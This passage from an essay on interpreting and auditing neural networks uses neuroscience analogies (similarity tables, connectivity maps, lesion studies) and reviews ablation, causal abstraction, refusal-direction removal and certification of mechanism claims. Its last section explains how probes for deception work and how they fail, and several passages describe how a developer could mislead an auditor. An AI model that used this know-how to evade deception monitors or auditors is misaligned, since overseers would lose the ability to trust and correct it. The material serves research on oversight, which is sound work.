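This depends on the hidden layer itself. A network with one hidden unit that should return its input unchanged could multiply by 100 and then by 0.01, or multiply by 1 twice. If the second weight is too large by 0.01, the first version doubles its output, while the second is wrong by only 1%. Large activations magnify errors in the weights that follow them, and large outgoing weights magnify errors in the activations. The networks that best withstand noise in their weights keep both small and contain no irrelevant patterns. Their activations can still differ by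 a rotation or reflection, but neither changes the similarities, so the training data determine the whole table of similarities.

The proofs cover only linear networks, but experiments suggest that something similar holds more widely. Braun and colleagues trained a network with a non-linear step to recognise handwritten digits, then altered it until its activations for 1,024 training images together resembled a picture of two elephants. The altered network still gave each training image the same label as before. They also added units to trained networks without changing any output, and the enlarged networks' performance declined faster than the originals' when noise disturbed their weights.

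Matching tables are therefore better evidence if there is reason to think that both systems had to withstand noise in their weights or keep their weights and activations small. Brains probably face such noise, because the strength of their connections fluctuates. Ordinary training may favour small weights, but an auditor can't rely on this if the developer wants to mislead. Such a developer could add units that feed into nothing and give them whatever activations would make an updated model's table resemble the old model's.

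### Activity that rises and falls together

Brain researchers also look for mechanisms by studying how activity in different places is related. Maps of structural connectivity record physical links, such as bundles of fibres between regions, while maps of functional connectivity record which places are active at the same times. To make a functional map, researchers divide a brain scan into voxels, or place electrodes at standard distances on the scalp, and link two places if their signals are correlated.

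Critics deny that such a map explains how the brain works. Kostić and Khalifa, in *Does Functional Connectivity Explain?*, quote Craver's objection that "the nodes aren't working parts, and the edges are only correlations". The voxels come from a grid that researchers impose on the brain. Two regions may be correlated because a third drives them both, or because the person's breathing, heartbeat or head movements affect both signals.

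Jonas and Kording tested the chip with Granger causality, which measures whether one region's past activity improves predictions of another region's future activity. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But it missed the effect in the other direction during Pitfall, and during Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently. Jonas and Kording could tell which results were right only because the chip's design was known.

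Kostić and Khalifa defend functional connectivity. They accept, for the sake of argument, that correlations between arbitrary regions explain nothing by themselves, but say critics wrongly expect each link on a connectivity map to be a cause. A correlation can be part of an explanation in other ways. For example, high winds and dry conditions can explain a wildfire because they occur together. Similarly, a map may identify hubs, which are regions linked to many of the brain's systems. Damage to these regions causes unusually widespread problems.

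This defence of the maps is reasonable, but a correlation still doesn't establish a mechanism. For the hubs, the evidence of a causal role comes from the damage, and the map suggests where damage would matter. If an auditor finds two groups of units that are always active together when a model refuses a request, the auditor has a good place to intervene but does not yet know whether either group causes the refusal.

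### How far the analogy goes

Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study complex trained networks as biologists study organisms, by breaking a capacity down into simpler functions, assigning these to parts of the network, manipulating the parts, and putting the system back together to check the result. This approach would supply some of the hypotheses that the chip study lacked. But brains and networks differ, so some of neuroscience's methods are more useful for networks than for brains, and others are less useful.

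Human brains share a broadly similar anatomy, so researchers can combine scans from many people and expect a region found in one person to be in roughly the same place in another. Separately trained networks lack this shared layout, as He and colleagues found for attention heads, which makes any method that carries a location over from one model to another less reliable. Hu and colleagues report that a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly constant across training and model size while the parts that carry it out change. This favours methods that compare what groups of parts do.

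Brains also have an evolutionary history, and biologists can compare related species to infer what a structure is for. They cannot rerun evolution, but a network's developer can study copies saved during training or train the network again with one thing changed. Claims about what training favoured in a network may therefore be easier to test than claims about what natural selection favoured in a brain, if the developer kept the copies and shares them.

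A network with fixed weights can start each test from the same state, so researchers can change one word of a request and attribute the difference in activations to that word. A brain changes with every experiment and never responds exactly the same way twice, so neuroscientists usually have to average over many trials to see such an effect. An auditor with only behavioural access also benefits from repeatability, although the service's output may be partly random and the developer may update the model between tests.

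Recordings from brains are incomplete. A scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow nerve activity too slowly to capture events that last thousandths of a second. In an artificial neural network, researchers can record every activation exactly. This helps with methods that trace information from one part to the next, but it makes unguided searches more dangerous, because a search through millions of activations has many more chances to find a pattern by accident. The researchers who studied the chip also had a complete recording, and they could not tell from it what to look for.

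The greatest advantage of networks over brains is that they are easier to intervene on. Researchers can set any activation to any value, observe the effect and undo the change, whereas a surgeon can't restore tissue after removing it. Researchers can also expose dead-salmon findings, which are artefacts of the method, by checking whether they also appear in a copy of the network with random weights. Neuroscience has no equivalent control because nobody can make a brain with normal anatomy and random connections.

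## Does disabling a part show what the part does?

Disabling a part of a system can show that the system relies on it for a task under the conditions tested, but does not by itself show what the part contributes. Even if disabling a part changes nothing, the part may still be able to do the task. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain injuries change behaviour, have argued about these inferences for decades, and researchers who disable parts of neural networks face many of the same difficulties.

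### What two patients revealed about memory

A person with an injured knee may be able to walk but not run. This doesn't show that walking doesn't use the knee, because running may demand more of it. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) use this example to explain the weakness of a single dissociation, in which damage impairs one task and spares another, in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*. In 1955, the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed looking for a double dissociation, in which one patient fails only the first of two tasks and another fails only the second.

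*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes a classic pair of patients. Surgeons had removed part of both temporal lobes from one of them, a man known as HM. He could still repeat six digits in order, but he couldn't commit new events to long-term memory. The leading theory of the 1960s held that information reaches long-term memory by passing through short-term memory. This theory could explain HM's case, because he could have lost something that only the later stage needs.

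A patient known as KF had poor short-term memory but normal long-term memory, although the same theory ruled this out. After a severe head injury, he could recall only the first of two digits he heard, but he scored normally on a test of learning pairs of items. Tim Shallice, who later studied KF with Elizabeth Warrington, at first told her that such a case was "theoretically impossible". KF's case shifted support towards theories in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store for spoken material.

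Comparing patients in this way assumes that healthy people's minds have the same components, and that an injury can remove components but not add new ones. Researchers who study networks don't need the first assumption, because they can damage two copies of the same network in different ways. But they still need a dissociation in each direction. When Reblitz-Richardson deleted the refusal direction in OLMo-3, refusals stopped but moral judgments barely changed. This is a single dissociation, so the moral judgments might have survived only because they were easier. That explanation would be much less likely if deleting another direction impaired the judgments but not the refusals.

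### One system that looks like two

Some apparent double dissociations come from different amounts of damage to a single system. The scores below are invented.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A, mild damage | 95% | 70% |
| Patient B, severe damage | 10% | 30% |

Patient A does better at task 1 than at task 2, and patient B does the reverse. But different amounts of damage to one resource could produce all four scores if task 1 withstands mild damage and then collapses, while task 2 declines steadily. Shallice's remedy was to compare the patients with each other, requiring A to beat B at task 1 and B to beat A at task 2. Damage to one resource can't produce this pattern if more damage never improves performance, because the less damaged patient would do at least as well as the other at both tasks.

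Even a double dissociation has other explanations. Two tasks might use the same two components but depend on them to different degrees. Shallice also pointed out that one patient may be blind at 9 degrees from the centre of vision and another at 15 degrees, although nobody would say that separate systems handle the two angles. Davies concludes that a double dissociation never proves that separate components exist. It supports their existence to the extent that separate components explain the evidence better than the alternatives.

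### A double dissociation in a simulated reader

The best-known challenge to the traditional inference came from a simulation. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, used networks to study a reading disorder in which people make errors of meaning, such as reading "river" as "ocean". One of these networks mapped a word's letters to its meaning, then its meaning to its pronunciation. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, examined the effects of damage to this network and found a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words, although the network had no separable components.

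Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes a network that learned 40 words, of which the concrete ones had more features of meaning than the abstract ones. Removing connections between the letters and the next layer mainly impaired abstract words. Removing connections to a group of "clean-up" units, which help the network settle on a precise meaning, mainly impaired concrete words, because concrete words relied more on those units. Patients show a similar contrast. CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones.

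Bullinaria replies that the two damaged places do contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so the remaining disagreement is about whether to call them modules. He suggests avoiding the word. He also warns that in a small network a single unit can carry so much of the signal that it acts as a module. When he and Nick Chater made such networks larger, the apparent double dissociations turned into single ones. But Bullinaria describes an exception in which damage spread across a whole network produces a double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones. Frequency and regularity both protect an item from damage, but not to the same degree.

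Malharin and colleagues repeated the test on a simpler network, with direct connections from letters to meanings and further connections among the meaning units. They trained ten networks on 80 words, copied each ten times, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. When the connections from letters to meanings were damaged, most copies did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, but at every level of damage some did the reverse. Random damage to one set of connections could therefore produce both halves of a double dissociation. Damage to the connections among the meaning units almost always harmed performance on concrete words more, which revealed a real division of labour.

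The first result depends partly on a generous criterion, which required only that some copies do worse on each kind of word. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism are just the two tails of a bell curve. Anyone who picks the most striking cases from a hundred damaged copies will probably find some at each end. Neuropsychologists often have only a few unusual patients to study, but network researchers can repeat the damage many times and report the whole distribution.

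### Back-ups and power supplies

Ablation can also mislead when researchers know exactly what they disabled. Suppose two parts of a model each score how dangerous a request is, from 0 to 1, and the model refuses if the larger score is above 0.5. Both parts score a request for a nerve-agent recipe at 0.9.

| Parts disabled | Larger score | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9 | Refuses |
| The first | 0.9 | Refuses |
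| The second | 0.9 | Refuses |
| Both | 0 | Complies |

A researcher who disabled one part at a time would wrongly conclude that neither is involved in refusal. Disabling parts in pairs would correct the mistake here, but there are soon too many combinations to test. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Raising one part's score to 0.9 during a harmless request is a test that needs fewer runs. If the model then refuses, that part can cause a refusal, even though the model can refuse without it.

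The opposite mistake is to credit a part with a task that it only makes possible. In another imaginary network, every possible answer gets a score, and one part supplies a number *g*, normally 1, that multiplies all the scores. Setting *g* to 0 makes all the scores equal, so the network can no longer add, translate or refuse. A researcher who tested only addition might call this part an adder, although it does nothing specific to addition. Someone who tested only one game could have made the same mistake about the transistors whose loss stopped all three games on the old chip.

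Testing other tasks helps expose this mistake, but partial damage can hide it. If a smaller *g* makes the scores more sensitive to noise, close decisions will fail first. Addition might then fail while translation still works, just as an injured knee can prevent running but not walking.

### What to put in the part's place

To disable a part of a network, researchers usually replace its activity with zero, its average over many inputs, or its activity on another input picked at random (resampling). The choice can reverse the conclusion, as three simple parts of an imaginary yes-or-no system show.

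| What the part does | Set to zero | Set to its average | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always holds 10, which later steps need as a fixed supply | Fails | Works | Works |
| Holds +1 or −1 equally often, but later steps use only its size | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Holds +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", which later steps turn into the answer | Fails | Fails | Right half the time |

Setting parts to zero makes all three look essential. Using each part's average instead restores the fixed supply, but the other two parts average 0, a value neither takes in normal use. Later steps may then fail because they have never received that value, not because they lack information. Resampling uses only values that the part produces in normal use, so it shows that only the third part carries the answer.

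Resampling is not always the better choice. It tests whether the system uses the variation in a part's activity, so it would miss the constant activity that the part supplies, which matters to someone who plans to delete the part. The result also depends on where the replacements come from. If a researcher resamples a harm detector using only other harmful requests, the detector's activity and the system's refusals will hardly change. Replacements from harmless requests would be a much stronger test.

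Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction by setting the activity along it to zero. Zero may be an unusual value for that activity, which could explain part of the loss of refusals. But adding the direction increased refusals, so the unusual value is less likely to be the whole explanation.

### Networks that compensate

A network can also respond to the damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled attention layers in language models while the models recalled facts, and found that another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off units at random during training and might be expected to teach a network to cope with losses. They also found that some late layers reduce the score of the most likely next token. Such a layer could partly hide earlier damage if it reduces the score less when the damage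 has already lowered it.

Compensation can make a part's total effect differ from its direct effect. Suppose a layer adds 5 points to the score of the right answer. When a researcher disables it, a later layer adds 3 points more than usual, so the score falls by only 2. If the researcher also holds all later layers at their original activity, the score falls by the full 5. The 2-point fall is the total effect, which is what would happen if someone deleted the layer. The 5-point fall is the direct effect, which is what the layer normally adds to the score directly.

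More recent work suggests that layers adjust to one another even when undamaged. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured what each layer adds to a model's running total of activations. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The average cosine between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, which means that the second cancels about a fifth of the first if the two are equally large.

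The pattern was missing from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. It was also missing from OLMo 7B after 5% of training but had begun to appear by 21%, so the model learned it. When Patrawala and colleagues altered one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. Disabling a layer should therefore remove both its contribution and much of the correction that normally follows, making the layer look less important than the size of its contribution suggests.

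Self-repair doesn't necessarily break the neuropsychologists' rule that damage adds no new components, because the compensating layer was there before the damage. Davies makes the same point about patients who find another way to do a task after an injury. But self-repair does mean that the damaged system's behaviour is not simply the healthy system's behaviour minus the damaged component's contribution.

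### Where a fact is and where to change it

People often want to locate a part so that they can change it. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether locating a fact in a language model helps to change it. They located facts with a method called causal tracing. They first disturbed the model's activations for the subject of a sentence, so that it could no longer complete the sentence correctly. Then they restored the activations one layer at a time to see which layers brought the answer back. They also edited the weights at different layers to make the model give a new answer. The layers where restoring the activations worked best were not reliably the layers where editing worked best.

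Changing a model's answer by editing a layer shows that the layer can control the answer, not that the original fact was stored there. Similarly, if the first messenger in a relay reads a number from a book and passes it on, any later messenger can change what the last one announces. An auditor checking whether a developer has removed dangerous knowledge should be cautious for the same reason, because an edit might block one route to the answer and leave the knowledge in place.

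### Units that prefer sentences

In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues applied a standard neuroscience procedure to language models. Brain researchers find language areas by comparing activity while people read sentences with activity while they read lists of made-up words. The team made the same comparison in models and selected the units that responded much more strongly to sentences. Disabling these units lowered scores on language tests far more than disabling the same number of randomly chosen units.

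The random units are an important control. In the 1930s, Karl Lashley reported that rats forgot a maze after losing any sufficiently large area of cortex, but lost the ability to tell levels of brightness apart only after damage to one particular area. Teuber took this to mean that damage can have a general effect, which depends on its size, and a specific effect, which depends on its location. Disabling the same number of random units controls for the general effect.

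The study doesn't rule out that the selected units act like a power supply, which many abilities depend on. Units that respond strongly to sentences may be more active than average, and disabling highly active units could do more harm regardless of their function. A better comparison group would contain equally active units that don't respond especially strongly to sentences. Researchers would also want to show that some other ability survives, which is hard in a language model because most tests of arithmetic or reasoning are written in language. The study supports the claim that the selected units matter for language, but not the claim that they do nothing else.

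### From an effect to a function

Even when an intervention has a specific effect, researchers still have to interpret what it shows about the part's function. In *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions*, Mace (2025) discusses experiments on the dentate gyrus, part of the brain's hippocampus. Researchers marked cells that were active while mice explored a new place, then switched those cells on while the mice received shocks somewhere else. The mice later froze with fear in the first place, where they had never been shocked. The researchers concluded that the cells store memories. According to Mace, at least six proposed functions fit the result, including that the cells only point to memories stored elsewhere in the brain.

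Mace identifies two obstacles. Neuroscientists can't hold the rest of the circuit still while they change one part, and they have to choose in advance which possible functions to compare. Artificial networks largely remove the first obstacle but not the second. She recommends varying the task to distinguish between the possible functions, as a later study did. In that study, switching off the dentate gyrus in mice after training at first seemed to leave their memory of the shocks intact. When the researchers added a harmless place similar to the one where the mice had been shocked, the affected mice had trouble telling the two apart, which showed that the function was narrower than "memory retrieval".

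The choice of task can also determine the label. Rathkopf (2013), in *Localization and Intrinsic Function*, calls a function "task-bound" if its description relies on the behaviour an experiment asks for. By 1984 there were 20 theories of what the hippocampus does. Researchers who used mazes proposed that it records maps, while those who tested associations between smells proposed that it supports a form of reasoning. Rathkopf argues that no brain area has a behavioural task as its main function, just as no brain area exists for playing a tennis forehand. "Refusal direction" is also a task-bound label, and the direction may do something more general that matters for refusal.

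A part may also do different things in different conditions. *Context and Neural Function* (Barack, 2024) describes an experiment that disrupted signals in the nucleus accumbens, a brain area involved in motivation. At some sites, this made rats eat and drink in a quiet, familiar place but behave fearfully in a noisy one. A researcher who tested the rats in only one place would have identified only half of these sites' function, and possibly not the half relevant to their question.

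Some philosophers conclude that a part's function changes with its context. Barack instead distinguishes what a part can do from what it does on a given occasion. An engine piston compresses fuel and air when the car accelerates, but it can also compress air to help the car brake. It keeps both abilities even while using only one. Barack therefore allows a fixed description of a part's abilities if the description states the conditions for each. Other changes, such as brain damage from a stroke, can alter the abilities themselves. By analogy, a new prompt may change which abilities a part of a network uses, while further training may change which abilities it has.

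### What an ablation claim has to state

An auditor who receives the claim "these 20 attention heads make the model refuse" needs several details before relying on it:

- how the researchers chose the heads, and whether they tested them on fresh requests
- what replaced the heads' activity, including which inputs any averages or resampled values came from
- whether later layers were free to respond
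- which requests and settings the researchers used
- which other abilities they tested, and how much each declined
- what happened when they disabled other heads of similar number and activity
- whether they looked for back-ups by disabling parts together

A useful report might then state that replacing the heads' activity with activity from harmless requests, while later layers could respond, cut refusals of 500 weapons requests from 96% to 12%. Disabling 20 equally active heads cut refusals only to 93%, and the model's arithmetic and translation did not change. These invented results would be good evidence that the heads carry something the model needs to refuse such requests. They would not show that the heads detect danger, because the heads might only pass on a decision made earlier. To test whether they do detect it, the researchers could disable the heads and ask the model which requests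 are dangerous. If it still answered correctly, the detection must happen elsewhere or in more than one place.

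## What does access to the internals add?

Access to a network's internals lets an auditor establish claims about its parts that no behavioural test could settle. The auditor can disable a part to test whether the network needs it, and can control what replaces the part to test what information it carries. These methods work best for narrow claims. Nobody has used them to produce a complete list of the mechanisms in a large model, and a flexible enough method can find almost any algorithm in almost any network.

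### Swapping one judgment for another

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. It presents two pairs of objects and asks whether the pairs are alike in one respect: either both pairs contain matching objects or neither does. An obvious algorithm has three steps:

1. Check whether the first two objects match.
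2. Check whether the last two objects match.
3. Answer "yes" if both checks gave the same result, and "no" if they didn't.

A network can follow this algorithm without having a single unit for each check. In a simplified version of Geiger and colleagues' example, each object is a 0 or a 1, and four hidden units hold these values:

- Unit 1 holds max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and unit 2 holds max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁).
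- Unit 3 holds max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄) and unit 4 holds max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃).

The network adds units 1 and 2, adds units 3 and 4, and answers "yes" if the totals are equal. When the first two objects match, units 1 and 2 are both 0. When the objects differ, one unit is 1, and the order of the objects determines which. The claim to test is that units 1 and 2 together encode whether the first two objects match.

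Suppose the network's input is (1, 1, 0, 1). The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". The auditor then replaces the activity of some units with their activity for another input, the donor, whose first pair doesn't match. If the replaced units carry the result of the first check, the network should now answer "yes", as it would if neither pair matched.

| Units replaced | Donor's first pair | Units 1 to 4 afterwards | Algorithm predicts | Network answers |
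|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0, 0, 0, 1 | No | No |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 and 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 only | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 only | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | Yes | No |

There are 256 combinations of input and donor. Replacing both units gives the predicted answer in all of them, while replacing only unit 1 gives it in 168, or 66%. This percentage is called the interchange intervention accuracy. The first check is therefore a functional component of the network, but it corresponds to the pair of units, not to either one alone.

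An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the two always have matching effects. Changing the network, running it and translating its state into the algorithm's terms must give the same result as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running that.

Trained networks are rarely as tidy as this one. When researchers trained a network on the same puzzle, they couldn't match the algorithm's steps to any sets of units. They succeeded after rotating a hidden layer's activations, which means describing the same activations along new axes. The experimenter converts the activations to the new axes, replaces the values on some axes with the donor's, and converts the result back. Distributed alignment search finds suitable axes by adjusting the rotation until the network's answers after each replacement match the algorithm's predictions. It can find a function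 that lies along a direction, as one number's contribution did in the adding network B.

### The price of a claim

He and colleagues offer a general theory of how many trials an auditor needs to establish a claim about a mechanism. In each trial, the auditor chooses an input, may intervene on some parts, and records the result. The theory compares the true mechanism with a rival, which is the mechanism hardest to distinguish from it among all those that would make the claim false. The information distance *D* is the average evidence per trial against this rival when the auditor divides the trials among the available tests in the best way. The evidence from one trial is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely its result is under the true mechanism than under the rival.

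An auditor can certify the claim only if *D* is greater than zero. Certifying means using a rule that accepts a false claim with a probability of at most α. Any such rule that is sure to accept the true claim eventually needs an average of at least this many trials:

log(1/α) / *D*

For an error level α of 5%, log(1/α) is about 3. Suppose an auditor wants to certify that swapping certain attention heads gives the predicted answer more than 90% of the time. The rival hypothesis that is hardest to rule out is a success rate of exactly 90%.

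| True success rate | *D* | Minimum average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.071 | 42 |
| 95% | 0.017 | 180 |
| 91% | 0.00057 | 5,200 |
| 90.5% | 0.00014 | 21,000 |

Close to the threshold, halving the gap between a score and the threshold means the claim takes about four times as much testing to establish. Two models may both need exactly two heads to reach the 90% threshold, but if one model's best pair barely passes, the claim will take far more testing to establish for that model.

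The rule of three for clean safety tests follows from the same formula. If a model never fails, the hardest alternative to rule out for the claim "it fails less than a fraction *p* of the time" is that it fails exactly that often. Each clean test provides −ln(1 − *p*), or about *p*, of evidence against that alternative, so the auditor needs about 3/*p* tests.

When *D* is zero, the rival gives every result with the same probability as the true mechanism, so more trials don't help. An auditor who compares the recurrent network with the chain described earlier, using only inputs and outputs at the delay where they match, therefore cannot certify that the recurrent network has a φ above zero. By contrast, He and colleagues calculate that recording one inner unit would give odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, even if the sensor misread one trial in ten. Recording all four units would reach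 the same odds in about four trials.

Partial access to the internals can also leave *D* at zero. When He and colleagues left one of four units unrecorded, networks whose φ differed by as much as 1.13 bits produced identical data. The largest φ such a network can have is 1.21 bits. In another case with two unrecorded units, the data depended only on the product of two numbers that measured the units' reliability, so values of 0.8 and 0.4 would look the same as 0.64 and 0.5, however long the recording. A single intervention on one of the unrecorded units removed the ambiguity. An auditor who is allowed to alter activations can therefore settle a question that further recordings of the same units would leave open.

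### Live audits of seven models

He and colleagues applied the theory to seven open language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The models had to complete sentences with the right name, recall capital cities or answer multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, the researchers searched for small sets of attention heads that seemed to carry the answer. They registered claims such as "at most three heads are enough at the 90% threshold", along with a predicted range for the number of trials, and then tested the claims with new interventions.

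The audits certified 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims. The ranges were meant to be right 80% of the time, so they were slightly wider than necessary. Every certified set of heads also passed its threshold on a separate sample of prompts.

The certificates are stricter than common practice, in which researchers measure many candidate sets on one batch of prompts and report the best. That set's score is often partly due to luck. In the six GPT-2 models, He and colleagues tested claims that were false by half a percentage point. The common method accepted them 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. The certificates accepted none in 3,600 audits.

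They also audited refusal in the five models that refused most harmful requests. With 120 to 200 queries per model, they certified that each model has a direction whose removal stops it from refusing in more than 90% of cases. After removal, the models refused at most 1.4% of 572 harmful requests, compared with 65% to 91% before. Adding a direction made them refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. A reply counted as a refusal if its first 12 tokens contained a refusal phrase, so the audit did not measure whether the replies to harmful requests were useful.

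The work is a 2026 preprint, and other researchers have had little time to check it. Its claims are also narrow. A certificate for a set of heads covers only their effect at the last position of prompts from a particular source. It doesn't show how the heads obtain the answer or what they do in ordinary conversation. None of the audits tested a claim as broad as "this model has no hidden objective".

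### Thousands of explanations for one network

Certifying that a set of parts is enough doesn't show that it is the only such set. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build this function from simpler logical steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and accept either.

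Starting from the network, the researchers found 85 circuits that each computed the function perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, they could interpret each circuit's units as logical steps in about 536 consistent ways, which gave more than 45,000 explanations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

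As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from the circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from the algorithms. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after four functions.

The 85 circuits don't necessarily contradict each other, since several parts of a network may each be able to do the same job. They conflict only if someone claims that one of them is the mechanism the intact network uses. The two algorithms are more troubling, because both passed the test that was supposed to distinguish between them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they studied toy networks and that the problem might not affect large language models, but they argue that someone would have to show that it doesn't. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished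 handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

For some purposes, an auditor doesn't need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that one could accept any explanation that predicts a network's behaviour or helps people control it. An auditor can also test whether two models work in the same way without explaining how either works. Sun and Toneva applied their equivalence test to GPT-2 and Pythia models that complete sentences with the right name. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This matches earlier studies, which found that the families use different circuits for this task. A test like this could help an auditor decide whether findings about one version of a model still apply to the next.

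### When the mapping does the work

Causal abstraction requires a mapping between the network's activations and the steps of the algorithm. The mapping can be simple, such as a rotation, but the definition also allows much more complicated ones. Suppose every input produces different activations in some layer. A mapping could then identify the input from its activations, compute what the algorithm would do with that input, and select new activations that make the network give the required answer. The network would pass every interchange test, even though the mapping would contain the algorithm.

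In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that a suitable mapping exists for any algorithm and any network under these conditions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list is infinite, as is true of texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's steps.
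- The network gives the right answers for the task.

Without a restriction on the mapping, then, the claim that a network implements an algorithm says almost nothing about how the network works.

Their experiments show that such mappings can be found in practice. They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on completing a sentence with the right name. A mapping that was itself a small neural network reached perfect interchange accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. With a linear mapping, accuracy came close to perfect only for the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and it rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did.

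The linear mapping looks more trustworthy here, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring it. They know of no principled way to balance a mapping's complexity against its accuracy. Even the linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task.

A further experiment suggests testing a mapping on sentences with names that were not in its training data. The flexible mapping failed on such sentences, although it had succeeded on new sentences with familiar names. It had apparently learned something about particular names instead of finding a general mechanism in the model.

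### Which mappings should count?

Geiger and colleagues discuss the same problem with another system for the matching puzzle, which has two inner parts. The first checks whether the first pair matches, and the second works out the final answer directly from all four objects. Neither part checks whether the second pair matches, but an observer can calculate this from their values, because the second pair matches exactly when the two parts hold the same value.

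With this translation, the system passes the tests for the three-step algorithm, but the interventions are awkward. To make the system respond as if the first pair matched, the experimenter has to fix the first part's value and also rewrite the second part's rule to depend only on the last two objects. It is debatable whether this system uses the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues think the answer depends on what the explanation is for. If the aim is to explain one precisely defined behaviour, they are inclined to accept the translation because it shows how to control the system. They also see a benefit in Sutter and colleagues' theorem, which gives a method for such control, although the required interventions may be too complex to carry out.

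Usually, though, people want to know what a system will do in cases they haven't tested. Suppose a child has solved the puzzle with shapes and faces, and the experimenter replaces the faces with arrows. If the child checks each pair separately and can tell up from down, the same algorithm should work immediately. An explanation based on a contrived translation gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues therefore argue that when prediction matters, the mapping should pick out states that fit how the system itself works.

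This argument lends some support to linear mappings. A layer usually begins by multiplying the previous layer's activations by weights and adding the results, so it can easily use information that lies along a direction. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict how language models would handle changed versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira. But small recurrent networks can store sequences non-linearly, which a search limited to linear mappings could miss. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no similar case in a pretrained large language model, and they expect the right restriction on mappings to differ between kinds of system.

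A developer who wanted to report a particular mechanism could keep making the mapping more complex until that mechanism appeared. An auditor can guard against this by requiring the developer to say which mappings are allowed before seeing the results. The developer should then apply the same method to a copy of the system with random weights and test the mapping on new kinds of input.

### Probes for deception

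Probes are simpler than causal abstractions, and a developer could run one on every reply a model gives. Deception is an obvious target because a successful lie looks honest in the output. Researchers often score these probes by how frequently they rate a random deceptive response as more deceptive than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on realistic cases of concealment. The probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even this error rate could overwhelm the people who check the flags. If 100 responses in 100,000 are deceptive, a probe that catches 95 of them also flags about 1,000 honest responses, so more than 90% of its flags are false.

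High scores may also depend on test material that resembles the training material. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested probes on Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes scored at least 0.998 on clean data, but their scores collapsed when the style of the text changed. Training them on varied styles raised their average scores to between 0.979 and 0.983, even for styles not used in training. But probes trained on one subject area still failed to transfer to others.

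*Rift* (2026) found that some probes transfer well. One built on a Qwen model detected deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2, and others worked across languages and ways of asking for a lie. The prompts for lies were longer than the honest ones, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting length. To rule this out in the language tests, the researchers added filler to the honest prompts, raising their average length from 43 tokens to 73, the same as the prompts for lies. The probes still transferred between languages. These results don't contradict Kumar's, because a change of language is a different test from a change of subject. However, a probe trained on requested lies may partly detect the request, which would be missing if a model deceived people without being told to.

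Probe accuracy also depends on the model. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish deceptive arguments from honest ones. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but were 70% to 80% accurate on models with more than 7 billion. Accuracy exceeded 90% on versions of the larger models trained to reason before answering.

More elaborate internal tools don't always do better than probes. Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse on practical tasks than linear probes, and one in which they did worse than random baselines. Behavioural tools also did better than internal ones in AuditBench's comparison of audits. An auditor who reports a success with an internal tool should therefore also report how well a simple probe and ordinary questioning did on the same problem.

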